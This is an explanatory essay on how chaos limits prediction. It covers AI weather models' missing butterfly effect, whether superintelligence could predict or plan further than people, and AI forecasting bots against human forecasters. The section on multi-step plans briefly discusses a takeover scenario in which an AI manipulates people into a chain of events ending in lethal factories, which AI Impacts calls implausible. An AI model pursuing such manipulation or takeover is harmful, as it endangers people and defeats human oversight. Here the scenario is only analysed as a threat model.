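Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six AI models in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* and looked for six signs of the multi-scale butterfly effect. These included fast early error growth, error growth in areas of rain, and a forecast horizon that stops lengthening as the starting error shrinks. To test for the last sign, they ran the models for 45 days with ten sizes of starting error.

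ICON's forecast horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days as the starting error shrank. The horizon here is the time until the energy of the differences reaches a quarter of its maximum. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, each tenfold reduction in the starting error kept extending the horizon by the same amount, as in Lorenz's three-variable model.

Several other AI models did seem to have a limit, of about 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but numerical error caused it. These models use low-precision arithmetic on graphics processors, and the rounding acts like a small random disturbance. When Selz and Craig ran two of them, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, on ordinary processors, the fast early growth of errors disappeared. GraphCast kept some of that growth, but its errors were spread evenly around the globe instead of concentrated where it was raining.

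Selz and Craig blame the training data. The reanalyses and other estimates of the atmosphere used in training have errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test. A network trained on them has no examples of what such a small difference does.

### Ensembles that make their own uncertainty

All but one of those six models produce a single forecast from each starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that produce ensembles by adding random numbers inside the network: AIFS's ensemble version, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves physical equations for large-scale motion and uses a network for the rest. The study compared 50 forecasts from each model, all for the same June 2021 date, with ECMWF's physical ensemble.

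In weather patterns thousands of kilometres across, the AI forecasts spread apart at a realistic rate. In all four models, the largest differences between forecasts also moved to larger scales over time, as they should. But Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models do not reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors well.

The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At a scale of about 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the physical ensemble's spread, and their spread remained smaller throughout. The other three models had about as much spread as the physical ensemble at the first step, when that ensemble's spread was already at its maximum, so they could not show rapid growth. The test used differences of ordinary size on a single date, and it is weaker evidence about the intrinsic limit than Selz and Craig's experiments.

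It did find another physical flaw in three of the AI models. In the physical ensemble, energy moved from the smallest scales to larger ones over several days. NeuralGCM roughly reproduced this, but the three models without physical equations did not. AIFS and GenCast even gained energy at small scales, perhaps because the random numbers they add at neighbouring points are unrelated.

### Better forecasts from less detail

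*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that coarse-graining causes both the models' missing butterfly effect and their surprising accuracy. The ERA5 data leave out small motions and some variables, and training on states six or 24 hours apart leaves out the fast changes in between.

They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simple system that Lorenz designed to have two scales of motion. It has eight slow variables, X, which stand for large weather patterns, and 32 fast variables, Y, attached to each of them. With the settings they used, each slow variable follows

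dX_i/dt = X_(i−1)(X_(i+1) − X_(i−2)) − X_i + 20 − (sum of its 32 Y variables)

The first term links neighbouring patterns, the second damps them, and the constant 20 drives the system. The last term lets errors in the fast variables spread to the slow ones. The fast variables follow a similar equation but change about ten times as quickly.

Because the equations are known, the researchers could choose exactly how much of the system to give each network. They trained some networks on the slow variables alone and others on all 264 variables, with time steps equivalent to between 36 minutes and six hours of weather. All the networks had the same design and trained on nine million examples. The table compares the two extremes.

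| | Slow variables only, six-hour steps | All variables, 36-minute steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Error in the slow variables after 4.5 days** | Smallest | About seven times larger |
| **Growth rate of tiny errors in the slow variables** | About an eighth of the true rate | Close to the true rate |
| **Do smaller starting errors grow faster?** | No | Yes |
| **Forecasts run backward in time** | Useful for a while | Fail quickly |

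The network with complete data behaved more like the real system but forecast it much less accurately. Every network makes small errors at each step. In the complete version, errors in the fast variables grow quickly and spread to the slow ones. The coarse version leaves out the fast variables and learns only their average effect on the slow ones. A tiny error in the coarse version takes about a day and a half to grow by a factor of e, compared with about five hours in the true system.

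The test forecasts started from exactly known states, so the errors came from the networks' imperfect rules. Solving the true equations from the same states would have given almost perfect forecasts over those 4.5 days. Ignoring the fast variables is therefore not an advantage in itself. Leaving out detail helps when a forecaster's rules for that detail are slightly wrong, as every weather forecaster's are.

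Simulating every eddy in the atmosphere exactly would take a supercomputer far longer than the age of the universe, but AI models forecast large weather patterns well without doing so. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that finer grids also bring diminishing returns for large-scale forecasts in physical models, partly because the small motions these grids add make errors grow faster.

### From 9.3 days to 2.0

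Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in a real weather model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Huawei trained four separate networks for it, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally use the 24-hour network as much as possible and the others only to fill in the hours between. The researchers instead ran each network on its own.

Forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height stayed above the usual 60% threshold for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network, but for only 2.0 days with the one-hour network. But the one-hour network came much closer to ICON's behaviour when the starting differences were tiny. Errors grew fastest at small scales, reached their maximum there first, and then spread to larger ones.

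The loss of accuracy may have a simpler cause than the butterfly effect. Each use of a network adds a new error, and a one-day forecast uses the one-hour network 24 times but the 24-hour network only once. The fast growth of tiny differences is harder to explain by these added errors, because two runs from identical states stayed identical.

The Lorenz 96 experiments help separate the two explanations. Networks trained only on the slow variables lacked the butterfly effect even when they took the shortest steps, so taking many small steps is not enough to produce it.

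Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour network has the real butterfly effect. Its errors did not grow mainly in areas of rain, and at the smallest scales they became larger than is physically possible. The network also became unstable near the poles, and the researchers left those regions out of their main measurement of error growth.

### Forecasting yesterday from today

The same team trained networks to run backward, estimating the previous day's weather from the present day's. Their backward model, trained on ERA5, stayed above the 60% threshold for 6.5 days into the past, while the matching forward model stayed above it for 9.1 days into the future.

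A physical model cannot do this, because friction and mixing destroy information about small details. In heat flow, for example, a ripple in temperature with wavenumber k fades as e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how easily heat spreads. When the equation is run backward, the ripple grows as e^(κk²t), and the shortest ripples grow fastest, so even a slight error in the present state soon overwhelms the calculation. When the researchers ran the equations of Lorenz 96 backward, the solution diverged in less than five days of simulated time.

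Data assimilation can reconstruct the past because it uses observations from the past, whereas the backward networks had only a single later state. The networks succeeded for several days because the coarse data left out most of the small, fast motions that would have made the calculation diverge. In the Lorenz 96 model, the backward forecasts failed once the training data included those motions.

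The useful backward forecasts are another sign that these networks have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. The learned system is not fully reversible, since the past was consistently harder to predict than the future. The difference was generally larger in the tropics, where rain and other irreversible processes are stronger.

### Which models should we believe?

Selz and Craig conclude that physical models are more reliable than AI models for studying whether forecasts have an intrinsic limit. The physical model ICON showed the signs of the butterfly effect on grids from 2.5 to 80 km, and its errors grew where theory predicts. Results differed among the AI models, and for some of them also varied with the processor used.

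Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that an AI model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with a physical one, since the current understanding of the butterfly effect relies heavily on physical models with known faults. They also question Selz and Craig's explanation, because their own networks lacked the butterfly effect even when trained on simulation data, which had no data assimilation errors. In Lorenz 96, the effect appeared when the data were complete, although the training still rewarded average forecasts. This makes coarse-graining the better-supported cause of the missing effect.

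AI models need far less data than an older theory predicted. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10^30 years of records, because the atmosphere almost never returns to nearly the same state. About 40 years turned out to be enough. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a close match to the present weather, but a neural network can learn from many partly similar situations, including some from other regions.

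Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The physics of AI weather models* that AI models may be solving physical equations of their own. They found that models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways. They hypothesize that each grid point acts like a particle moving through an abstract space towards a state of lower energy. If they are right, AI models may contain a useful simplified theory of large-scale weather.

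Even a good simplified theory could be wrong about the intrinsic limit. The true equations of Lorenz 96 have the butterfly effect, but the network that forecast it best did not. Anyone who used that network to measure the limit would have wrongly concluded that smaller starting errors always bring the same gain. Suppose two real atmospheres differ only in their small eddies and have different weather two weeks later. A coarse model gives both the same forecast, which must be wrong for at least one of them, so slow error growth in the model doesn't make the real atmosphere more predictable.

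The absence of a butterfly effect in AI models is therefore weak evidence against an intrinsic limit. The exact figure of two weeks is still open to reasonable doubt, because physical models also approximate small motions and could make errors grow too fast or too slowly. AI forecasts made in advance have not settled the question. The best Pangu-Weather network reached 9.3 days, well inside the supposed limit, and GraphCast's month-long forecasts used information that was available only afterwards.

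Selz and Craig suggest that training an AI model on physical simulations with slightly different starting conditions might give it a butterfly effect. But the AI model would have learned that effect from the simulations, so it could not provide an independent check on them.

Reducing the starting error to a tenth of today's level steadily lengthens the forecast in both ICON and the AI models without a limit. Below that level, ICON's gains shrink towards zero while the AI models' gains continue. Real forecasts could therefore show which is right only if forecasters measured the atmosphere about ten times more precisely than they do now.

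## Does chaos put a ceiling on superhuman prediction?

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone, including a superhuman AI, can predict a chaotic system in detail. People are already close to that limit for some systems, but for others an AI might be able to predict several times further ahead than people do now.

Heninger and Johnson start from an extreme case. They imagine a superintelligence with as much thinking ability, computing power and memory as it wants, constrained only by the laws of physics. Anything this AI can't predict, weaker AIs can't predict either. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

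1. Some of the systems people care about are chaotic, so small errors in the known state grow exponentially.
2. Some error always remains. Every instrument has finite precision, and thermal noise and quantum effects set a floor that no instrument can get below.
3. Because errors grow exponentially, reducing the starting error lengthens the forecast only logarithmically.
4. So even unlimited intelligence cannot predict the details for long.
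5. Planning depends on prediction, so extra intelligence is much less useful wherever a plan depends on those details.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that extra intelligence adds little to a task when something else is scarce, just as extra pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes. He lists several such obstacles, including a lack of data, the slow pace of physical experiments, and the complexity of some systems. He argues that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict "only marginally further ahead" in a chaotic system than today's people and computers can.

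Amodei has a weaker AI in mind than Heninger and Johnson do. His AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, but it has limits. He used the same definition again in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

### Computing power or measurement error?

Amodei explains the claim about chaotic systems in a footnote, starting with computing power. Small errors compound exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. He adds that "in practice measurement error may degrade this further".

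For chaotic systems with few variables, measurement limits forecasts more than computing power does. In Lorenz's three-variable model, measuring the starting state a million times more precisely adds about 15 time units to the forecast, however long the forecast was before. If the starting state is known exactly, a millionfold increase in computing power makes the forecast 16 to 32 times as long, because the work grows only as the fourth or fifth power of the forecast time.

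Amodei's own example, the three-body problem, is similar. Boekholt and colleagues computed reliable outcomes for nearly all of their simulated systems, but no astronomer could measure the position of a star or black hole precisely enough to match those calculations.

The footnote applies better to the atmosphere, where extra computing power often goes into finer grids. Each refinement adds less forecast time than the one before, as in Palmer's series.

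Even in the atmosphere, measurement would be the obstacle to forecasting if computers were powerful enough. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that a future AI economy might produce 10^15 times as much energy as today's and have computers a million times more efficient, which would bring many calculations that are impossible today within reach. Together, these would give about 10^21 times as much computing as today, far more than a two-week forecast of every eddy in the lower atmosphere would need, but nobody could measure the starting values for that forecast.

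### The ceiling and the headroom

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page by Heninger and Johnson, uses the word "headroom" for the gap between human abilities and the best possible ones. A task might have little headroom because it is very easy or very hard. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that most people learn to force a draw as children, so an AI can't play it any better. Predicting a pinball's path over many bounces is so hard that neither people nor AI can do it. Chess has plenty of headroom, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997.

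Chaos puts a ceiling on prediction, but to know how far that ceiling is above human performance, we also need to know how well people predict now. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay complained that it merged these two questions. The commenter agreed that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at 100 times human speed. Such an AI still couldn't forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but it could do far more than humanity can.

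Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, also argues that the existence of limits to prediction does not mean humans are near them. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on a limited supply of energy. Sotala sees no obvious reason why extra intelligence should stop improving learning at the level these constraints happen to allow.

In the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament in which people forecast world events, the best participants were known as superforecasters. According to Sotala, they were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Both groups could read the same news, so the difference probably came mostly from how they used it. Sotala adds that some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider vastly more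 factors than the others did. The result suggests that most forecasters were well below the ceiling, but it doesn't show how far below it the superforecasters were. It also concerns world events, which may not be chaotic in the strict sense.

Forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes are useful for about ten days, and researchers estimate from simulations that the ceiling is two to three weeks. Even a perfect forecaster could therefore at most about double the current range.

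That could still make forecasts much more accurate. If better starting states extended every forecast by five days, a six-day forecast would be roughly as accurate as a one-day forecast is now. At the historical rate of progress, people would need around 50 years to gain those five days. An AI that gained them in five years would be far ahead of human forecasters for decades, even though the same limit applied to both.

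### What a millionfold gain in precision adds

How much chaos limits prediction depends on the system. Under the horizon formula, reducing the starting error a millionfold extends the forecast by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, Lyapunov times, and the length of a Lyapunov time varies from system to system.

AI Impacts roughly estimates that the Lyapunov time for chaos in neurons is typically less than a second. For the slow churning of the Earth's mantle, it is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years and may be tens of millions. A millionfold gain in precision would therefore typically extend a forecast by less than 14 seconds for neurons, and probably by at least 1.4 million years for the mantle, perhaps more than 100 million.

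Neither forecast would change much for a human planner. Fourteen seconds is too short for most plans, and chaos in the mantle is too slow to limit predictions over a human lifetime. Earthquakes are still hard to predict, according to AI Impacts, because scientists struggle to measure what is happening inside a fault and because rock breaks much faster than the mantle moves. An AI with better instruments might measure faults much better than people do.

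Whether a gain counts as marginal also depends on how good the existing measurements are. In the formula, the length of a forecast is proportional to the number of digits between the starting error and the largest error the forecaster will accept. A millionfold improvement in measurement always adds six digits, so a forecaster who had only one could predict seven times as far ahead.

| Starting error now, as a share of the acceptable error | Digits now | Digits after a millionfold improvement | Length of the new forecast |
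|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1 | 7 | 7 times as long |
| A thousandth | 3 | 9 | 3 times as long |
| A millionth | 6 | 12 | Twice as long |
| A trillionth | 12 | 18 | 1.5 times as long |

Amodei's phrase "only marginally further ahead" therefore fits systems that people already measure very precisely, but it is less convincing for systems they measure badly and could measure better.

The table assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, which is probably false for the atmosphere. Simulations by Selz and colleagues suggest that cutting today's starting error by a factor of a million would add only about five days to the forecast, not the 24 to 30 days expected if each extra digit of precision added the same amount of time. The logarithmic rule therefore overstates how far ahead an AI could predict the weather, and Heninger and Johnson could have made a stronger argument.

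### Could an AI build better instruments?

Heninger and Johnson are right that there is a limit to how precisely a system can be measured, but today's instruments are usually far from reaching it. A second commenter on their essay pointed out that it matters who is predicting, since a superintelligence might be much better than people at collecting information about a system.

Amodei accepts something like this. Physicists have many clever theories about particles but too little data to choose between them, so superintelligence might not help them much, except by helping them build a bigger accelerator faster. Over longer periods, though, he expects intelligence to help overcome many such obstacles, partly by making it possible to build tools that collect new data.

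The essay's main evidence comes from biology. Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, guesses that about one major discovery a year produces more than half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as better microscopes and cheaper genome sequencing. Small groups of researchers tend to make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests talent matters more than luck or money. Amodei therefore thinks AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold by supplying many more talented researchers. These are one person's estimates, and biology may be unusually rich in undiscovered tools.

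An AI would need new kinds of instruments, because adding more of the existing ones improves precision slowly. If averaging were the only way to reduce random errors, a millionfold gain in precision would take a trillion times as many readings. Better placement would help, but someone would still have to build the instruments and launch the satellites. Amodei also counts the speed of the physical world among the limits on what intelligence can do.

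A commenter on the *Machines of Loving Grace* thread suggested that AI might instead extract much more information from the same observations. This has a limit too, because even perfect data assimilation cannot extract information the observations don't contain.

Instruments cannot improve past the physical floor on measurement error. The exact height of that floor makes little difference, because the length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the initial precision. Even the large correction to Heninger's floor for pinball added only about ten bounces to the forecast.

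### Patterns that people have missed

The five steps also apply to people, who have imprecise instruments, live among chaotic systems and need predictions to make plans. If the argument showed that an AI couldn't plan successfully, it would show that people can't either, yet people have built bridges and landed on the Moon.

Heninger and Johnson don't conclude that an AI would have little advantage over people in general. That conclusion would require a further premise, that people have already found most of what is predictable in the world. Chaos theory doesn't support this, and the premise would be hard to reconcile with the scientific progress that most people expect even without superhuman AI.

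The history of weather forecasting is evidence against such a ceiling. Thousands of scientists worked on physical weather models for decades, with daily feedback on their mistakes, and AI models still improved on them by up to a day of lead time. If that much room for improvement remained in one of the most carefully studied chaotic systems, there is probably more in systems that have been studied less.

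An AI might also find better things to predict. Heninger and Johnson give the energy spectrum of a turbulent fluid as an example of a pattern that survives chaos. AI Impacts mentions a related idea, the researcher John Wentworth's "natural abstractions", his term for such lasting quantities. The paths of the molecules in a gas quickly become unpredictable, but its temperature and pressure still help predict its behavior. Heninger and Johnson accept that such patterns are hard to find and that a superintelligence might discover some that people have missed.

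The new patterns would not recover the lost details. Knowing a fluid's energy spectrum doesn't help predict which way a particular eddy will turn. How much undiscovered patterns could improve an AI's predictions therefore depends on what it is predicting, and nobody can reliably estimate the improvement until the patterns are found.

AI Impacts also mentions a weakness in the first step of the argument. Many systems that people care about have many variables, and it is hard to prove whether and when such systems are chaotic. Even if they are, someone may be able to redesign them so that the chaos disappears or stops mattering. AI Impacts concludes that only some chaotic systems are truly unpredictable.

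### When a small advantage is enough

A similar argument against powerful AI comes from the theory of computation. Many useful problems get harder so quickly as they grow that an enormous computer can solve only slightly larger ones than a small computer can. If slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards, the argument goes, AI will never matter much.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of this argument and concludes that limits on computation show at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". One objection is that complexity theory usually describes exact solutions to the worst cases, but approximations are often good enough. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is hard, yet researchers found a route through about 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

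This objection applies only partly to chaos, because an approximate forecast of a chaotic trajectory soon becomes useless, unlike an approximate route, which stays approximately right. Approximation helps when the forecaster wants a probability or an average instead of one exact path. It also helped the AI weather models, which left out fast details they could not predict anyway.

Gwern's point that small advantages can decide competitions applies more directly to chaos. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the program Komodo would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. Similarly, a forecaster who can predict only slightly further ahead than competitors may win most of the time, and small gains can accumulate over many decisions.

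This reply is about the value of a forecast, so it doesn't contradict the logarithmic rule. An extra day of warning before a hurricane could save many lives, while an extra day in a forecast of Jupiter's orbit has no value. Heninger and Johnson infer small gains in usefulness from small gains in forecast length, and that inference needs separate evidence for each task. A LessWrong commenter on Heninger's pinball essay made the same complaint, that a calculation about a ball's path does not show how well anyone could play the game.

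### Plans with many steps

The argument is strongest against plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions. AI Impacts describes a kind of story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a series of events too complicated for anyone to follow, ending with tiny factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because at least one link in the chain would depend on something unpredictable. It also admits that few people's worries about AI rest on a plan like this.

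Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility, but expects a superhuman AI to have the same kind of advantage over people that an expert at a game has over a novice. The expert can't work out the whole game before the first move either, but still beats the novice by responding better as the game develops.

In 2022, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability on average than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve longer time horizons. Barak and Edelman inferred that people assisted by specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI.

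AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, although Heninger and Johnson wrote the page to explain how chaos limits AI. Good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply, and the Swedish pattern could just mean that leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma. Intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic system, and people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

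## Does the limit carry over to people, markets and politics?

The limit carries over in part. Some human affairs depend on chaotic physical events such as the weather, and nobody can predict those affairs in detail further ahead than the events themselves. But nobody can calculate a forecast horizon for an election or a war. The calculation needs a list of state variables, rules for how they change over time, and a way to measure how far apart two states are. Physicists have all three for a pendulum, but social scientists haven't agreed on any of them for politics, so calling politics chaotic is usually an analogy.

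A failed forecast about people therefore doesn't reveal much by itself, because the forecaster may have lacked measurements or a good theory, or the outcome may have depended on chance. These causes are easiest to tell apart in single nerve cells and become harder to separate as the system gets larger.

### From nerve cells to brains

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence for chaos at each scale. The best experiments on a single neuron used the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to derive equations with four variables. These equations can produce steady, repeating or chaotic activity, and real axons behave similarly. Some of the experiments used electrical and chemical stimulation very unlike anything in a living animal. Judging by other experiments, however, neurons can also be chaotic in nearly natural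 conditions.

Small networks can be chaotic too. In one network of guinea pig neurons, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, measuring the neurons a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

The retina can respond chaotically to a flashing light. Below nine flashes a second, it responds to each flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeats every two flashes, above twelve it repeats every four, and above fifteen it becomes chaotic. Simple equations such as the logistic map become chaotic through the same series of doublings, which random noise would be unlikely to produce. Neurons in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells also normally fire chaotically, but they switch to a repeating pattern when the rabbit recognises a smell it has learned.

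The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is ambiguous. Each scalp electrode records millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal readings show chaos or noise. Epileptic seizures, however, are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Chaos theory helps to predict them, because the measured Lyapunov exponent begins to fall minutes before a seizure starts.

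AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within a second. This confuses the Lyapunov time with the forecast horizon, which could be several seconds for a very accurate copy. The difference doesn't matter in practice for predicting how a person will vote.

A bigger uncertainty is how much the chaos affects behaviour. It is easy to predict where a commuter will be at nine tomorrow morning, even though the commuter's neurons may be unpredictable a few seconds ahead. AI Impacts suggests several reasons why much behaviour is predictable. The relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time, or their chaos may have stable averages. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because their brains are similar. Nobody knows how often unpredictable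 activity in single neurons averages out before it affects what someone does.

### Weather and history

The weather gives a firmer reason to expect limits on political prediction. On 9 August 1945, an American bomber carrying an atomic bomb reached its main target, the Japanese city of Kokura. Cloud and drifting smoke hid the city, so the crew flew on and bombed Nagasaki. Two months earlier, even someone who knew the American plans exactly could not have predicted which city the bomb would destroy, because nobody can forecast the cloud over one city on one morning that far ahead.

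The accident decided the fate of tens of thousands of people in each city, but Japan's surrender a few days later probably didn't depend much on which of the two the bomb hit. So whether a society amplifies or damps small differences depends on which outcome one is trying to predict. AI Impacts notes that historians still argue about a version of this problem, whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history.

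Over longer periods, chance also affects who exists. Which sperm fertilises an egg depends on tiny differences in timing and movement, so a small change to the parents' day would probably have produced a different child. Forecasting politics 60 years ahead therefore means predicting the decisions of leaders who have not yet been conceived. Demographers can still estimate how many people will be born, just as climate scientists can predict averages without predicting individual storms.

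### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the atmosphere, people react to forecasts about themselves. Suppose everyone learns that a share worth $100 today will be worth $110 tomorrow. Buyers will immediately offer close to $110, so the price will barely rise tomorrow. AI Impacts therefore describes markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that discovering a pattern tends to destroy it. Some researchers have reported chaos in market prices, but AI Impacts is sceptical, because so many variables affect a market that chaos is hard to distinguish from noise, and because traders would quickly exploit any pattern that chaos theory revealed.

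This limit differs from the one in physical systems because it depends on what other people know. Better data gives a trader an advantage only until everyone else has it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and competitors with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

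A public forecast can still be right if the forecaster knows how people will react to it. Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954. Imagine a candidate who would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For each percentage point above 50 in a published forecast, overconfident supporters stay at home and cost the candidate a fifth of a point. If F is the published forecast, the candidate's vote is

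V = 52 − 0.2(F − 50)

A published forecast of 52% produces a vote of 51.6%, so it is slightly wrong. Setting the vote V equal to the forecast F gives 51.7%, which remains correct after publication. Real forecasters rarely know the reaction this precisely, so the obstacle is missing theory and data about how people respond.

### How far ahead can political experts see?

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock then spent about two decades collecting roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and simple rules that extrapolated recent trends did better than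 the experts. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for events about five years ahead.

The extrapolation rules used no information that the experts lacked, so part of the experts' error came from poor judgment. Better methods could have removed that part without better measurements. The superforecasters' results in Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, are further evidence that they could. Those five years therefore can't be a forecast horizon for politics, though people sometimes treat them as one.

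Accuracy also declines at different rates for different subjects. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. This is probably because a weapons programme takes years of work that specialists can follow, while a border may move after a government suddenly collapses.

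### Thirteen thousand facts about a child

Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred co-authors tested whether forecasts about people fail because forecasters have too little data. They did this in the Fragile Families Challenge and published the results in 2020. They used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. By the time the child was nine, the study had recorded almost 13,000 variables about each family.

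The organisers gave 160 teams these data, along with information about half of the families when the child was 15. The teams then had to predict six outcomes at age 15 for other families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored them with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than with guessing the average.

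A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. It used the mother's education, race and marital status at the birth, and a measure from age nine that was similar to the outcome. Complicated machine learning gained little over a formula that any laptop can run, so computing power was not the main obstacle.

The teams used very different methods but tended to go wrong on the same families, which suggests that the data lacked something important about those families. In a follow-up published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and identified two sources of error. The data left out some important circumstances, including events after the last survey, and covered too few families for an algorithm to learn rare patterns. Surveying more families would help with the second problem. For the first, it is hard to separate missing measurements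 from chance. A survey when the child was nine could have recorded a parent's poor health, but not a car accident three years later.

### AI forecasters against professionals

Since 2024, AI systems have provided another test of whether human forecasters are close to the limit. If AI systems greatly outperform the best people with the same public information, those people cannot have been close to it.

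Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. It calculates the bots' score on each question as

100 × ln(b/p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. A score of zero is a tie. The last column of the table converts each average score into the typical difference between those probabilities.

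| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals' lead in the last two seasons was far too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer's combined ranking of people and bots. They held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

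The spring tournament compared the teams on 99 short-range questions about subjects from politics to Tesla's car deliveries. The questions would all be settled between January and May, so no forecast reached more than about five months ahead.

In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks their main advantage is the amount of research they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The results were public, but most human forecasters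 would need a long time to find and read them. The bots therefore reduce a shortage of measurements mainly by using more computing.

### What the superforecaster comparison measures

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results on it that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still ranked the superforecasters ahead and projected a tie in November 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several systems had probably caught up.

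The human scores in this comparison date from July 2024, when thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions. AI systems have answered different questions since, and the organisers adjust for the difference in difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay the same. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

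Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions saw the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts were due. Copying that probability would have scored 70.9, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and the best AI system, from the company Cassi, scored 76.6. But of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than copying, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own basic models scored only 51.5 when they could not see the market's probability.

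The best AI systems and the best people now forecast these questions about equally well, but both get much of their information from a crowd of other forecasters.

### Are people already near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that people are already close to the limit because the events are partly random, which makes most of the remaining error "irreducible".

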